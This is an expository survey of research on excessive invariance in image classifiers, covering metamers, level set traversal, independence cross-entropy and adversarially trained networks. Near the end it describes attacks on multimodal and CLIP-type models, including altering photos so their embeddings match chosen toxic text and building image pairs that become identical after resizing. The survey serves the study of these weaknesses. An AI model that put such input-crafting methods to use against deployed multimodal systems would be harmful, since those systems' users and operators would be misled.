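Jacobsen and colleagues explain the failure with mutual information. The mutual information $I(y;x)$ between the label $y$ and the input $x$ is the average amount by which knowing $x$ reduces uncertainty about $y$. It cannot exceed the entropy $H(y)$, which is the uncertainty about $y$ before $x$ is known. For ten equally common digits, $H(y)$ is $\log_2 10$, about 3.32 bits.

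Since the fi-RevNet loses nothing, its code contains exactly as much information about the label as the image does, and the chain rule for mutual information divides this amount between the two parts of the code:

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s,z_n)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s)$$

The last term is what $z_n$ adds for someone who already knows the logits. Cross-entropy training affects the first term, because the average loss $L_{\text{CE}}$, in the same units, sets a lower limit for it:

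$$I(y;z_s)\;\ge\;H(y)-L_{\text{CE}}$$

As the loss approaches zero, $I(y;z_s)$ approaches $H(y)$. The total can't exceed $H(y)$, so $I(y;z_n\mid z_s)$ must approach zero. The logits then account for all the label information in the training images, and $z_n$ seems to contain none.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the information can be present twice. The chain rule works equally well in the other order:

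$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_n)+I(y;z_s\mid z_n)$$

Suppose every training image of a digit has a coloured tag in the corner, with one colour for each digit. A network whose logits depend only on the tag has $I(y;z_s)=3.32$ bits and a loss of zero. The shape of the digit is encoded in $z_n$, and $I(y;z_n)$ is also 3.32 bits. This information is the same as the tag's, so using the shape cannot lower the loss. Metameric sampling exposes this redundancy by combining the logits of one image with the unused part of another, which produces a picture where the tag and the shape, which always matched during training, indicate different digits.

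The argument also applies to losses other than cross-entropy. Any loss that depends only on the outputs and the label will leave redundant evidence unused if one cue is enough to reach its minimum. The argument doesn't determine which cue the network will use, or whether it will learn only one.

Research on the course of training addresses these questions. For one image, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

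$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_k}=P_k-y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. When the network gives the correct class a probability of 50 percent, the derivative for that class has size 0.5. At 99.9 percent it has size 0.001, so the image now influences the weights about 500 times less. If a fast-learned cue has already brought most images to this point, they supply hardly any signal from which the network could learn a second cue.

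*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its basic case, every example of a class contains one feature, only some contain another, and either feature alone identifies the class. A trained network does not confidently recognise an example that contains only the rarer feature. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a later and more general treatment, produced the effect with a small change to the data. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two groups of points in the plane, and its boundary followed the curved shape of the data. The experimenters then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the groups. A network trained on the shifted points used only their horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

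The same paper proves a version of the effect for two features that are coupled in training. Let $s_1$ be the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to the weaker one, in the paper's own notation. Then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{ds_1^2}<0$$

so making the strong feature stronger reduces what the network learns about the weak one. The proof concerns two classes and very wide networks, whose output changes almost linearly with their weights. The paper lists excessive invariance among the consequences and cites Jacobsen and colleagues as having reached a similar conclusion about cross-entropy.

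Gilmer and colleagues had already run an experiment relevant to the cause, although they were studying small perturbations. They started the quadratic network from a perfect solution, with all 500 weights in the correct range, and continued to train it with cross-entropy. The average loss fell, but more and more weights left the range, and after 1,000 steps a search could find errors again. The errors returned because training moved the network away from a perfect solution to reach a slightly lower average loss, not because the network had failed to find one.

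### Independence cross-entropy

If redundant class information in $z_n$ is the problem, training could penalise it directly. The loss that Jacobsen and colleagues propose, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier $Q$, which tries to predict the label from $z_n$ alone:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log P_y(z_s)+\log Q_\phi(y\mid z_n)\Big]$$

$P_y(z_s)$ is the probability the main classifier assigns to the correct class, $\theta$ is the invertible network's weights and $\phi$ is the weights of $Q$. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. In the second, training adjusts $\phi$ to make $Q$ as accurate as possible and adjusts $\theta$ to make it fail. In the example of the coloured tags, $Q$ would soon learn to classify the digits from the shape information in $z_n$, and training would have to change the network's code until $Q$ did no better than chance.

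The idea requires an invertible network, because an ordinary one could make $Q$ fail by erasing the shape, which would make the invariance worse. A fi-RevNet can't erase anything, so information that leaves $z_n$ has to go to $z_s$. If the loss works as intended, swapping the unused parts of two digits' codes can change the slant or thickness of the strokes but not the digit.

A theorem in the paper extends this to new data in which the old cues no longer agree. Write $I_{\text{new}}$ for mutual information in the new data and $I_{\text{train}}$ for mutual information in the training data, and suppose that training has achieved $I_{\text{train}}(y;z_n)=0$. The main assumption is that $z_n$ doesn't become more informative about the label when the data change. The reasoning also needs the two parts of the code not to be synergetic, meaning that $z_n$ must not reveal more about the label to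 someone who knows $z_s$ than it does by itself. Then

$$I_{\text{new}}(y;z_n\mid z_s)\;\le\;I_{\text{new}}(y;z_n)\;\le\;I_{\text{train}}(y;z_n)=0$$

and, by the chain rule, $I_{\text{new}}(y;z_s)=I_{\text{new}}(y;x)$. The logits then contain all the information about the label that the new images offer.

A small example shows why synergy must be ruled out. Let each image contain two binary cues, a shape $a$ and a marker $b$, which both equal the label throughout training. Suppose the network puts $b$ into its logits $z_s$ and uses $z_n$ to record whether the two cues differ. Then $z_n$ is constant during training, $Q$ can do no better than chance, and the loss is at its minimum. Now let the marker become random while the shape still gives the label. Neither the logits nor $z_n$ alone can now predict the label, but together they determine it, because the label is $b$ if the cues match and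 the opposite of $b$ if they differ. The network has minimized the training loss, yet its logits still do not depend on the shape.

The theorem has two further limitations when applied to a working classifier. First, it concerns only how much information the logits contain, and the softmax prediction may still be wrong. Logits that encode both cues can contain all the information needed while the largest logit still depends on the wrong cue. Second, in practice $Q$ gives only a lower bound on the label information in $z_n$, so a stronger $Q$ might predict the label where a weak one fails.

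### shiftMNIST

Jacobsen and colleagues tested the loss on shiftMNIST, a version of MNIST with an added cue that reveals the class. In the binary version, the cue is a small code of black and white pixels that identifies the digit. *Learning to Find Correlated Features by Maximizing Information Flow* (Shen, Li and Liu, 2019) describes the textured version, in which each digit has its own background texture, so that every 1 appears on one texture and every 2 on another. During training the cue always agrees with the digit. In the shifted test set it no longer does, and the correct label is the digit that a person reads. A network that has learned only the cue makes no errors in training but fails on the shifted test set.

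On the binary version the errors on the shifted test set were as follows:

| Network | Loss | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Cross-entropy | 73.8% |
| fi-RevNet | Cross-entropy | 57.1% |
| fi-RevNet | Independence cross-entropy | 34.7% |

Guessing among ten digits would give an error of 90 percent, so even the ResNet had learned something about the digits. The two fi-RevNets have the same architecture and differ only in their loss. Changing the loss cut the error by 22.4 percentage points, or 39 percent, which supports the proposed cause. But the fi-RevNet also made far fewer errors than the ResNet when both used cross-entropy loss, so both the loss and the architecture affect how much of the evidence a network uses.

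The remaining error of 34.7 percent is large for a task as easy as MNIST, where ordinary networks misread fewer than one digit in a hundred. The strokes of the digits were in every training image, and the invertible network could not discard them, so the new loss failed to make full use of the available information. The error was higher on the textured version, where the fi-RevNet with the new loss misclassified 60.0 percent of the shifted images, according to Shen and colleagues' comparison.

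Jacobsen and colleagues ended the abstract of their paper's first version, from November 2018, by saying that the loss showed promise to overcome one major cause of adversarial examples. They left this claim out of the later abstract, where they call the insufficiency of cross-entropy "a reason" for the failures and describe the new objective as encouraging a model to consider all task-dependent features. The later wording fits the size of the improvement better.

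Shen and colleagues repeated the textured test with a different remedy. Their ordinary convolutional network read the digit correctly in 12.4 percent of shifted images, barely better than guessing, and its answer matched the texture in 95.1 percent. They then added a term to the loss that rewards high mutual information between neighbouring layers, so that more information about the image reaches the logits. This raised digit accuracy to 54.5 percent without making the network invertible. The fi-RevNet reached 40.0 percent, but the comparison is biased towards the newer method because Shen and colleagues chose which trained model to report by its digit accuracy on validation images with random textures, the kind of data that the test was meant to withhold. When they selected for texture instead, digit accuracy was 31.8 percent.

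Shen and colleagues also question whether a perfect score is a sensible goal. The digit and texture labels are identical for every training image, so the training set never indicates which of the two the network should recognise. A person knows that the digit matters, but the network does not have that information. They argue that a network which learned both cues equally well should score about 50 percent. Their results fit this reasoning. When digit and texture disagree, one answer can match only one of them, and with ten equally common random textures they agree on about a tenth of the images. The two accuracies can therefore add up to at most about 110 percent. They add up to 107.5 percent for the ordinary network, and to 95.0 and 100.8 percent for the two models with the additional term. Most of the gain in digit accuracy was matched by a loss in texture accuracy.

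*Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves this point as a theorem. For any learning algorithm, there is a family of datasets that differ in how an irrelevant feature relates to the label. One fixed predictor is 90 percent accurate on all of them, yet the algorithm, after training on one, does no better than chance on some other. The proof constructs two families that share one dataset but in which the relevant and irrelevant features swap roles. The shared dataset alone doesn't determine which family it came from. Similarly, the textured training set would be equally suitable for a texture task, where a loss that made networks favour digits would do badly.

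A high error on the textured version therefore doesn't prove that the network is insensitive to the digit, since a network that detects both cues but classifies by texture would make the same errors. Metamers are more informative because they leave every logit unchanged. If exchanging the digit doesn't alter any logit, the network isn't responding to that exchange at all, whereas a network that merely gave the texture more weight would show some change in its logits.

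### Later remedies

*Gradient Starvation* proposes a simpler change to the loss, spectral decoupling. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat y\|^2$, where $\hat y$ is the vector of logits for the training images and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty stops the network from becoming extremely confident based on one cue, so the images still provide a signal for learning other cues.

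Its clearest test resembles shiftMNIST. In Colored MNIST the task is to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the digit's colour agrees with the label in 80 to 90 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images. Random label errors limit the achievable accuracy to 75 percent. On the test images, a network with ordinary training reached 23.7 percent and one trained with spectral decoupling reached 68.4 percent, close to the 73.0 percent of a network given only grey images. When the experimenters removed the digits and left the colour, both networks scored 9.4 percent, so both had learned to rely on colour. The network trained with spectral decoupling had also learned the shapes, and its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape usually determined its answer when the two conflicted.

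The method was also tested on telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85 percent of the training images. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40.4 to 83.2 percent, while average accuracy fell from 94.6 to 91.6 percent. For Colored MNIST, the experimenters had tuned the penalty with access to the test data. They caution that the result shows some control over which features a network learns, and is not a fair measure of performance on unknown data. The experimenters did not construct metamers in any of these tests, so the results show that a network can learn more of the available cues, but not how many different-looking images still share its logits.

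*Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023) adapts the contest between network and second classifier to ordinary architectures. It replaces the invertible network with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one encodes the image and the other reconstructs it from the code. This permits much more flexible designs but weakens the guarantee that all information about the input is preserved, on which Jacobsen and colleagues' argument depends. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct images like those in its training data and may lose information about any other input, including images that combine the cues of two classes in ways absent from that data.

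## Different images with matching representations or confidence

Researchers have to search for metamers in networks that cannot be inverted. Some searches adjust one image until its whole representation matches another's. Level set traversal, a method from 2023, keeps only the network's confidence in one class steady, but produces a continuous series of images between two photographs.

### Matching the representation

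Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, started with two photographs, a source $x_1$ and a target $x_2$. They used gradient descent to adjust the source's pixels until its representation was as close as possible to the target's:

$$x_1'=x_1+\arg\min_{\delta}\,\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

Here $R(x)$ is the representation, which has 2,048 activations in the paper's ResNet-50 networks, and $\delta$ is the change to the source image. The objective has no term for how the resulting image should look.

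In a standard network, the search brought the changed image's representation very close to the target's, but to a person the image still looked almost exactly like the source and unrelated to the target.

This is a stricter match than the one Jacobsen and colleagues found for the logits of a ResNet-152. If $w_c$ is the vector of weights behind the logit for class $c$, then

$$|S_c(x_1')-S_c(x_2)|\;\le\;\|w_c\|\,\|R(x_1')-R(x_2)\|$$

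and nearly equal representations guarantee nearly equal logits. Engineers also reuse representations for other purposes, such as measuring how similar two images are. A similarity measure built on this network would treat the two photographs as near duplicates.

Engstrom and colleagues then repeated the search on robust ResNet-50 networks, which they had trained on images with worst-case changes. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and each change had a total length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of at most 3. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a change of length 3 moves each value by about 0.008, or two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The robust ImageNet network classified 57.9 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 76.1 percent for the standard one. When an attacker could make changes of length up to 3, the robust network classified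 35.2 percent correctly and the standard one 0.1 percent.

In the robust networks, the same search turned the source into a picture that resembled the target in its main features, but not in every detail. This happened regardless of which photograph the search started from.

### How far the image has to move

Engstrom and colleagues also limited the length of $\delta$, using limits from about 2 to about 512, and recorded the closest match the search found. Two images of this size can differ by at most $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$, so the largest limit did not restrict the search. In the standard network, the search came close to the target's representation while the image was still near the source. In the robust network, it could not get close until the limit was far above 3, the length used in training.

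They concluded that in robust networks two images may need similar content to have similar representations. The distances alone don't establish this. If a representation changes slowly as the image changes, an image has to change a lot before its representation matches that of any distant target, and it could change that much without coming to look like the target. The pictures are better evidence, because recognisable features of the target had begun to appear in the source even under tight limits on how much it could change, when the representations still matched poorly.

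Engstrom and colleagues also tested one of the robust networks on unfamiliar targets. The network had learned only nine broad classes of animals, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab", and the targets were photographs from other ImageNet classes and random kaleidoscope patterns. The search started from noise, and the reconstructions again resembled the targets. A robust representation therefore keeps much visual information that the network's task doesn't require.

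A recognisable reconstruction shows what information reaches the second-to-last layer, but it doesn't show that the prediction depends on that information. The nine logits depend on at most nine weighted combinations of the 2,048 activations, so the representation can change in more than 2,000 independent directions without affecting any logit.

### What people see in the matched images

Engstrom and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, asked online workers instead. For each of 100 target images, the researchers adjusted random pixel values to match the target's representation, then asked workers whether the result looked more like the target or the starting noise. Workers chose the target 99.5 percent of the time for a robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 5.3 percent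 of the time for a standard one.

Adversarial training did not always have this effect. In the same survey on CIFAR-10, workers chose the target 96.0 percent of the time for a robust ResNet-18 but only 38.8 percent for a robust VGG-16, an older design without ResNet's shortcut connections.

Other experiments found the same weakness in many standard networks. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises 2023 work by Feather and colleagues, in which people sorted metamers from more than a dozen image networks into 16 classes. Metamers that matched an early layer were still fairly easy to interpret, but those that matched a late layer looked like noise, and people classified them at close to chance. Adversarial training improved recognition more than any other change but didn't bring it to the level of human invariance.

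All these searches stop at one matching image out of a vast number. The target itself always belongs to its own preimage, so a search that ends near the target doesn't rule out other matching images that look nothing like it. Nanda and colleagues went looking for those by adding a second term to the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{\|R(x_2)-R(x)\|_2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2}-\lambda\,d(x_2,x)$$

Here $d$ is LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from the early layers of a trained network, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search pushes the image away from the target's appearance. With this term, the search found images that looked nothing like the target, even for robust networks. The share of images closer in LPIPS to the target than to the starting noise fell from 51 to 14 percent for a robust ResNet-50, and from 42 to less than 1 percent for a robust ResNet-18.

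These percentages probably exaggerate the failure. LPIPS is stricter than people are. Without the extra term, only about half of the robust ResNet-50's images passed under LPIPS, while the workers accepted nearly all of them. The search also optimised the same measure that was later used to score its results, and no workers rated those images. Still, Engstrom and colleagues' contrast holds only when the search is free to end at any image, and robust representations still have some excessive invariance.

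Tausani and colleagues also found that how well other networks recognize such images depends on the search method. They made metamers that matched a late layer of a robust or a standard ResNet-50, then had other robust networks sort them into 12 classes. These networks correctly classified 99.0 percent of the robust network's metamers but only 12.1 percent of the standard network's, where chance was 8.3 percent. The gap was smaller with their own method, which looks for the largest change in that layer that a class unit tolerates. Accuracy was then 88.8 percent for the robust network's images and 63.6 percent for the standard network's. Part of the standard network's gain may come from the method's image generator, which was trained on natural images and tends to produce similar ones.

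### Level set traversal

Balasubramanian and colleagues set out to move from one photograph to another without any drop in the network's confidence. Their method, level set traversal, starts at a source photograph $x_s$ and heads for a target $x_t$ from another class. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the remaining difference, $\Delta x=x_t-x$, and the gradient $g$ of the cross-entropy loss for the source's class at the current image $x$.
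2. Remove from the difference its component along the gradient, and move by a small fraction $\eta$ of what is left:

$$\Delta x_\perp=\eta\left(\Delta x-\frac{g\cdot\Delta x}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

3. Correct the confidence by adding a small step against $g$, which lowers the loss for the source's class. No pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$ in this step.
4. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below its value for the source. Otherwise start the next round.

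On ImageNet, $\eta$ was 0.01, $\epsilon$ was 0.002 and the method ran for up to 400 rounds. The gradients of the loss and the confidence lie along the same line, so the second step leaves the confidence unchanged to first order. The third step corrects for the curvature of the level set.

Removing the gradient component from a step $\Delta x$ can prevent most of an image's movement toward its target or almost none of it. In an image with two pixels, suppose $\Delta x=(3,4)$ and the gradient is $g=(1,1)$. The component of $\Delta x$ along $g$ is $(3.5,3.5)$, and subtracting it leaves $(-0.5,0.5)$, so the image can hardly approach its target. A photograph can move in 150,528 independent directions, and removing the gradient component rules out only one of them, so the step can remain almost unchanged.

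In practice, the images approach their targets about as fast as they would with no restriction on the route. Without the restriction, each round would close 1 percent of the gap, so 100 rounds would leave $0.99^{100}\approx 37$ percent. In a test on 500 images with a standard ResNet-50, the root-mean-square difference from the target was 0.141 per pixel value after 100 rounds, 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300. The second and third figures are each about 37 percent of the one before.

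In one of the paper's examples, a sequence of images begins with a photograph of a goose and ends with a picture that looks to a person like a Scottish terrier. A standard ResNet-50 classified every image along the way as a goose with very high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues got the same result for every ordered pair of five photographs, which also included a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver. For a robust network, the final images sometimes contained faint traces of the starting photograph.

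The main measurements used about 1,000 source photographs, with five targets each, to test two ResNet-50 networks and two versions of DeiT-S, a vision transformer. Transformers divide an image into patches and exchange information between all of them, whereas convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 combine neighbouring pixels first. The robust versions had learned to withstand changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value.

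| Network | Difference from target | LPIPS distance | Confidence in source | Path confidence | Triangle confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Standard DeiT-S | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Robust DeiT-S | 0.046 | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The difference from the target is again the root-mean-square difference per pixel value. For the standard ResNet-50, it is about two brightness steps, which is very hard to see. The final images for the robust DeiT-S kept visible traces of the source but still looked much more like the target.

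Path confidence is the average confidence in the source's class along the straight line from the source to the final image, a simpler route than the method took. The standard ResNet-50 averaged 0.96 on these lines. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the resulting region as star-like, with the source in the middle and a straight arm towards each target they tried. Confidence collapses if the line continues even slightly past the final image.

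For the robust ResNet-50 and the standard DeiT-S, confidence along the path is higher than confidence in the source image. The correction step raises confidence and nothing in the method lowers it, so the images lie in a region where confidence stays near or above the source's value, not on one exact level set.

Balasubramanian and colleagues give a partial explanation for why a logit can stay constant along straight lines in ReLU networks. The logit has a constant gradient within each linear region, so each region rules out one direction. A line that crosses $n$ regions typically leaves $150{,}528-n$ directions perpendicular to all of their gradients. Even 10,000 regions would leave more than 140,000. This shows that many such lines can exist, but not that they should lead to recognisable pictures of other classes.

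Triangle confidence measures how wide the region is. It is the network's average confidence over 66 evenly spaced blends of the source and two of its final images, which form the corners of a triangle. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56, so its arms are fairly narrow and many blends of two arms fall outside the region. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.83, even though it was less confident about the source. Confidence was no more than 0.1 below the source's value across 79 percent of the robust network's triangles and 51 percent of the standard network's.

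Balasubramanian and colleagues take the robust ResNet-50's higher score as a sign that adversarial training worsens under-sensitivity. But the score is hard to read as an error rate, because a blend of a goose, a terrier and a meerkat has no clear correct label, and "goose" is correct when the blend is close to the goose image.

### Are these ordinary adversarial examples?

Sensitivity to small changes could be enough to explain the results of both experiments here, as it could for Jacobsen and colleagues' search on a ResNet-152. Engstrom and colleagues' altered image still looks like its source, but the standard network treats it as the target. Balasubramanian and colleagues mention an attack Sabour and colleagues published in 2015 that minimises the same kind of distance between hidden activations while limiting how much the image can change.

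The same objection applies to the final images of level set traversal. For the standard ResNet-50, a root-mean-square difference of 0.008 over 150,528 values corresponds to a total length of $0.008\times388\approx3.1$. When Engstrom and colleagues let an attacker change each image by a length of up to 3, a standard ResNet-50 classified only about one image in a thousand correctly. We should therefore expect to find a near copy of the terrier that the network misclassifies, and getting the network to classify it as "goose" in particular doesn't require a much larger change.

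So the objection is correct about the end points, which count as one type of example or the other depending on the reference image. It applies less to the images in between. To show this, Balasubramanian and colleagues ran ordinary targeted attacks on 1,000 pairs of photographs, slightly changing the first photograph in each pair until a standard ResNet-50 assigned it the second one's class. The median confidence in that class was high at both ends of the straight line from the second photograph to the altered first one, but fell almost to zero in between.

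Level set traversal also ends with a near copy of one photograph that the network assigns to another photograph's class, but there is no such dip in confidence along its line. Vulnerability to small changes therefore doesn't by itself produce a connected path. The path also makes the choice of reference image less important. Somewhere between the goose and the terrier, "goose" stops being the correct label, but the network's confidence doesn't change there. This is excessive invariance by definition, and it extends over a long stretch of images rather than a single pair.

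The correction step is the weak point in this reply, because each correction is a tiny adversarial change in favour of the source's class, and these changes accumulate in the final image. When Balasubramanian and colleagues left the corrections out to test how much they contribute, the images ended 0.093 from their targets on average, compared with 0.008 when corrections were included. The pairs must have started about 0.39 apart, judging by the 37 percent left after 100 rounds, so perpendicular steps alone covered roughly three-quarters of the distance. An image that far along would probably already look more like a terrier than a goose. Allowing corrections of just 0.0002 per value closed the rest of the gap.

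The connected paths therefore result from both weaknesses. The network is insensitive to most of the change from goose to terrier, and its sensitivity to very faint patterns makes it possible to complete the path.

Faint patterns are a less convincing explanation for the robust ResNet-50. The difference between its final images and their targets had a length of about 11, and the largest change to any one pixel value averaged 0.75, while training had covered changes of at most 0.016. These images are still sensitivity-based examples relative to the target, but they lie far outside the range in which the network had learned to be stable.

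The paths also show less than a matched representation does in one respect, because level set traversal controls only the confidence in the source's class. Other logits and the representation may change a great deal along a path, so a later processing step could still distinguish the goose from the terrier.

### Transformers, CLIP and multimodal models

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and many newer systems use vision transformers. Approximate matches between unrelated images are well established for open, medium-sized transformer classifiers. The evidence is narrower for CLIP-type encoders. For multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, the clearest result is caused by something outside the trained network.

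The DeiT-S results show that level set traversal works on a transformer. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) applies a search much like Engstrom and colleagues' to embeddings, the final vectors that transformers compute. If an image reaches the same embedding as a target photograph of a lizard, the rest of the system will treat it as a lizard too.

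Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, compared convolutional networks and transformers by making metamers for layers about 80 percent of the way through each network. At this depth, metamers of single networks were unrecognisable for both the convolutional VGG-19 and the transformer ViT-B. When each image had to match four standard convolutional networks at once, the images became natural-looking and recognisable. Much of a convolutional network's excessive invariance therefore seems to be specific to that network.

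The same treatment failed for four standard transformers, whose joint metamers looked neither natural nor recognisable. Transformers may share more invariances that people lack, or the search may work less well on them. Robust transformers gave images that looked natural but still scored low on recognisability, which Lukas and colleagues measured by checking whether classifiers gave the metamer and the reference image the same class.

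Tausani and colleagues tested two ViT-B/16 transformers. One was trained directly on ImageNet classes. The other was the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, with an added classifier that reached 78.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Other networks classified the resulting images poorly when the difference was maximised in pixels, and better when it was maximised in the middle or late layers. They did slightly better on CLIP's images in every case, but training on captions didn't remove the problem. The study didn't test whether people could classify these images.

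*Unaligning Everything* (2024) describes a search that subtly changes a photograph until its CLIP embedding matches that of almost any chosen text, including toxic phrases. The picture still looks like the original to a person, so this result is open to the same objection as Engstrom and colleagues' result for standard networks. Pairs of unaltered images avoid that objection. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) mention a 2024 benchmark by Tong and colleagues of "CLIP-blind" pairs, which are visibly different images with very similar CLIP embeddings. But they point out that the embeddings are only similar, not equal, so some model could in principle still tell the two images apart.

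Cakiroglu and colleagues built pairs of different images that become exactly the same model input. Most multimodal models shrink a picture before processing it, which can erase details. If a program halved an image's width by averaging pairs of neighbouring pixels, brightening one pixel in a pair and darkening the other by the same amount would leave the small version unchanged. Some changes also disappear under the more complex bicubic filter that these models commonly use. When it halves the width, adding the same multiple of 1, −3, 3 and −1 to four neighbouring columns of pixels does not change the result.

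They used patterns of this kind to draw marks that a person can see at full size. In one pair, the first image contains three marks and the second contains two, so the correct count differs. After shrinking, the two images are identical bit for bit. The construction worked for all 45 pairs they made for three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisualPRM-8B, and for none of 147 control attempts, which included patterns the resizing step does not cancel. They measured the models' outputs for 18 of the pairs and found no difference.

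These pairs satisfy the strictest definition of an invariance-based adversarial example if we count the resizing step as part of the system. The trained network receives identical input for both images, so the pairs aren't also small-perturbation attacks on it. For the same reason, they don't show what the network has learned to ignore, and retraining could not teach it to tell the two images apart.

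Such images are also unlikely to occur by accident. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 bicubic configurations and found that the construction was possible in the 17 that shrink the image by a whole-number factor and impossible in the other three. It also cannot work when a system keeps images at their original resolution. Even after they resized 200 benchmark images to a suitable size, only 48 could hold a hidden pattern, and the pattern was clearly legible in eight.

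None of these experiments included the largest commercial models. Both level set traversal and the search by Engstrom and colleagues need the network's gradients, which outside researchers can't compute without the model's weights. Tausani and colleagues' method needs no gradients, but it needs the response of a class unit, and a model that outputs text has no such unit.

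## Whether adversarial training reduces or increases the invariance

Adversarial training seems to reduce excessive invariance in some tests and increase it in others. Engstrom and colleagues found that a standard network gave similar representations to images that looked unrelated, while a robust network did so only when the images looked alike. But when Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits until people read them as other digits, robust networks missed more of the changes than a standard network did. These results are compatible because a robust network's outputs change slowly as the pixels change. This makes it hard to match a distant image's representation, but easy for the network to miss a small change that alters the correct label.

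### Why no single radius suits every image

Adversarial training asks for the same answer everywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each training image. This is reasonable only if no image within that distance belongs to another class. For an image $x$ of class $y$, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest change that gives it a new label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

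Suppose a network classifies $x$ correctly and never changes its answer within a radius $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the distance from $x$ to the nearest image of another class, that image gets the same label as $x$. It is then an invariance-based adversarial example, and the network is excessively invariant. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, there can be images outside the radius that people still assign to class $y$, and training does nothing to stop the network from misclassifying them. Too small a radius therefore allows excessive sensitivity but doesn't guarantee it.

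A better measure of distance would solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned with the oracle" if every image of the same class as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image of another class. Pixel distances don't have this property. Changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, while sliding the 3 sideways changes more pixels but leaves it a 3.

They also prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a distance, we could keep one labelled example of each class and assign every new image the label of its nearest example. That label would always be correct, because an aligned distance places every image closer to examples of its own class than to examples of other classes. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 for two images of the same class and 1 for all other pairs. The proof concerns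 only perfect alignment, so a better but still imperfect distance could still reduce both kinds of error.

The right radius also varies from image to image. Replacing the goldfinch in Tramèr and colleagues' illustration with a pineapple takes a change of length 19, far more than the length of 3 that Engstrom and colleagues used in training. But if an object is 10 pixels wide and 10 high, and its 300 colour values differ from the background by about 0.17, erasing it takes a change of length $0.17\times\sqrt{300}\approx 3$. A radius that is harmless for the goldfinch can therefore allow a change that erases a small object.

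### Handwritten digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks had become strongly robust. One of their attacks changed only a small number of pixels, while the other could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The pixel-count attack takes a digit, such as an 8, and finds the closest match among training digits of other classes after rotating, shifting, shearing and resizing them. If the match is a 3, the program groups the pixels where the two digits differ into clusters, applies every combination of these clusters to the 8, and uses an image generator to pick the result that looks most like a real digit. Successful examples changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. The second attack blends the digit towards an aligned digit of another class as far as the limit allows.

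One could object that the searches for metamers in ordinary networks merely exploited the networks' sensitivity to faint patterns. That objection doesn't apply to these digits, because neither attack uses the network under test or its gradients.

Each attack produced 100 altered digits. Forty people each classified 100 images, half of them unaltered, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70 percent agreed on a new digit. Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often a standard network and five robust ones gave the new label on the successful examples:

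| Limit on the change | Digits with a new label | Standard network agrees | Robust networks agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 55 of 100 | 80% | 27–58% |
| 0.3 per pixel | 21 of 100 | 33% | 0–19% |
| 0.4 per pixel | 37 of 100 | 51% | 8–27% |

Every robust network did worse than the standard one under every limit. Some of these comparisons involve changes that the defence was not meant to resist. For instance, the 27 percent in the first row belongs to a network trained against changes of limited total length. Without such cases, the range in that row is 38 to 58 percent, still well below the standard network's 80 percent.

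The second row covers only 21 images, so 33 percent is seven digits. In that row, the standard network also missed most of the label changes, so adversarial training made an existing weakness worse. A network that calls an altered 8 a 6 when people see a 3 also counts as disagreeing, so a wrong answer need not be the original digit.

The results are clearer for one certified network, whose designers proved that it classifies at least 87 percent of test digits correctly when no pixel changes by more than 0.4. On all 100 automated examples within that limit, including the unsuccessful ones, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time and agreed with people 63 percent of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. People saw a new digit in 88 percent of these, and the network agreed with people on 12 percent. In both sets, the rate of agreement equals the share of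 digits whose label hadn't changed, as we would expect if the network ignored the alterations. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where the alteration has made that label wrong.

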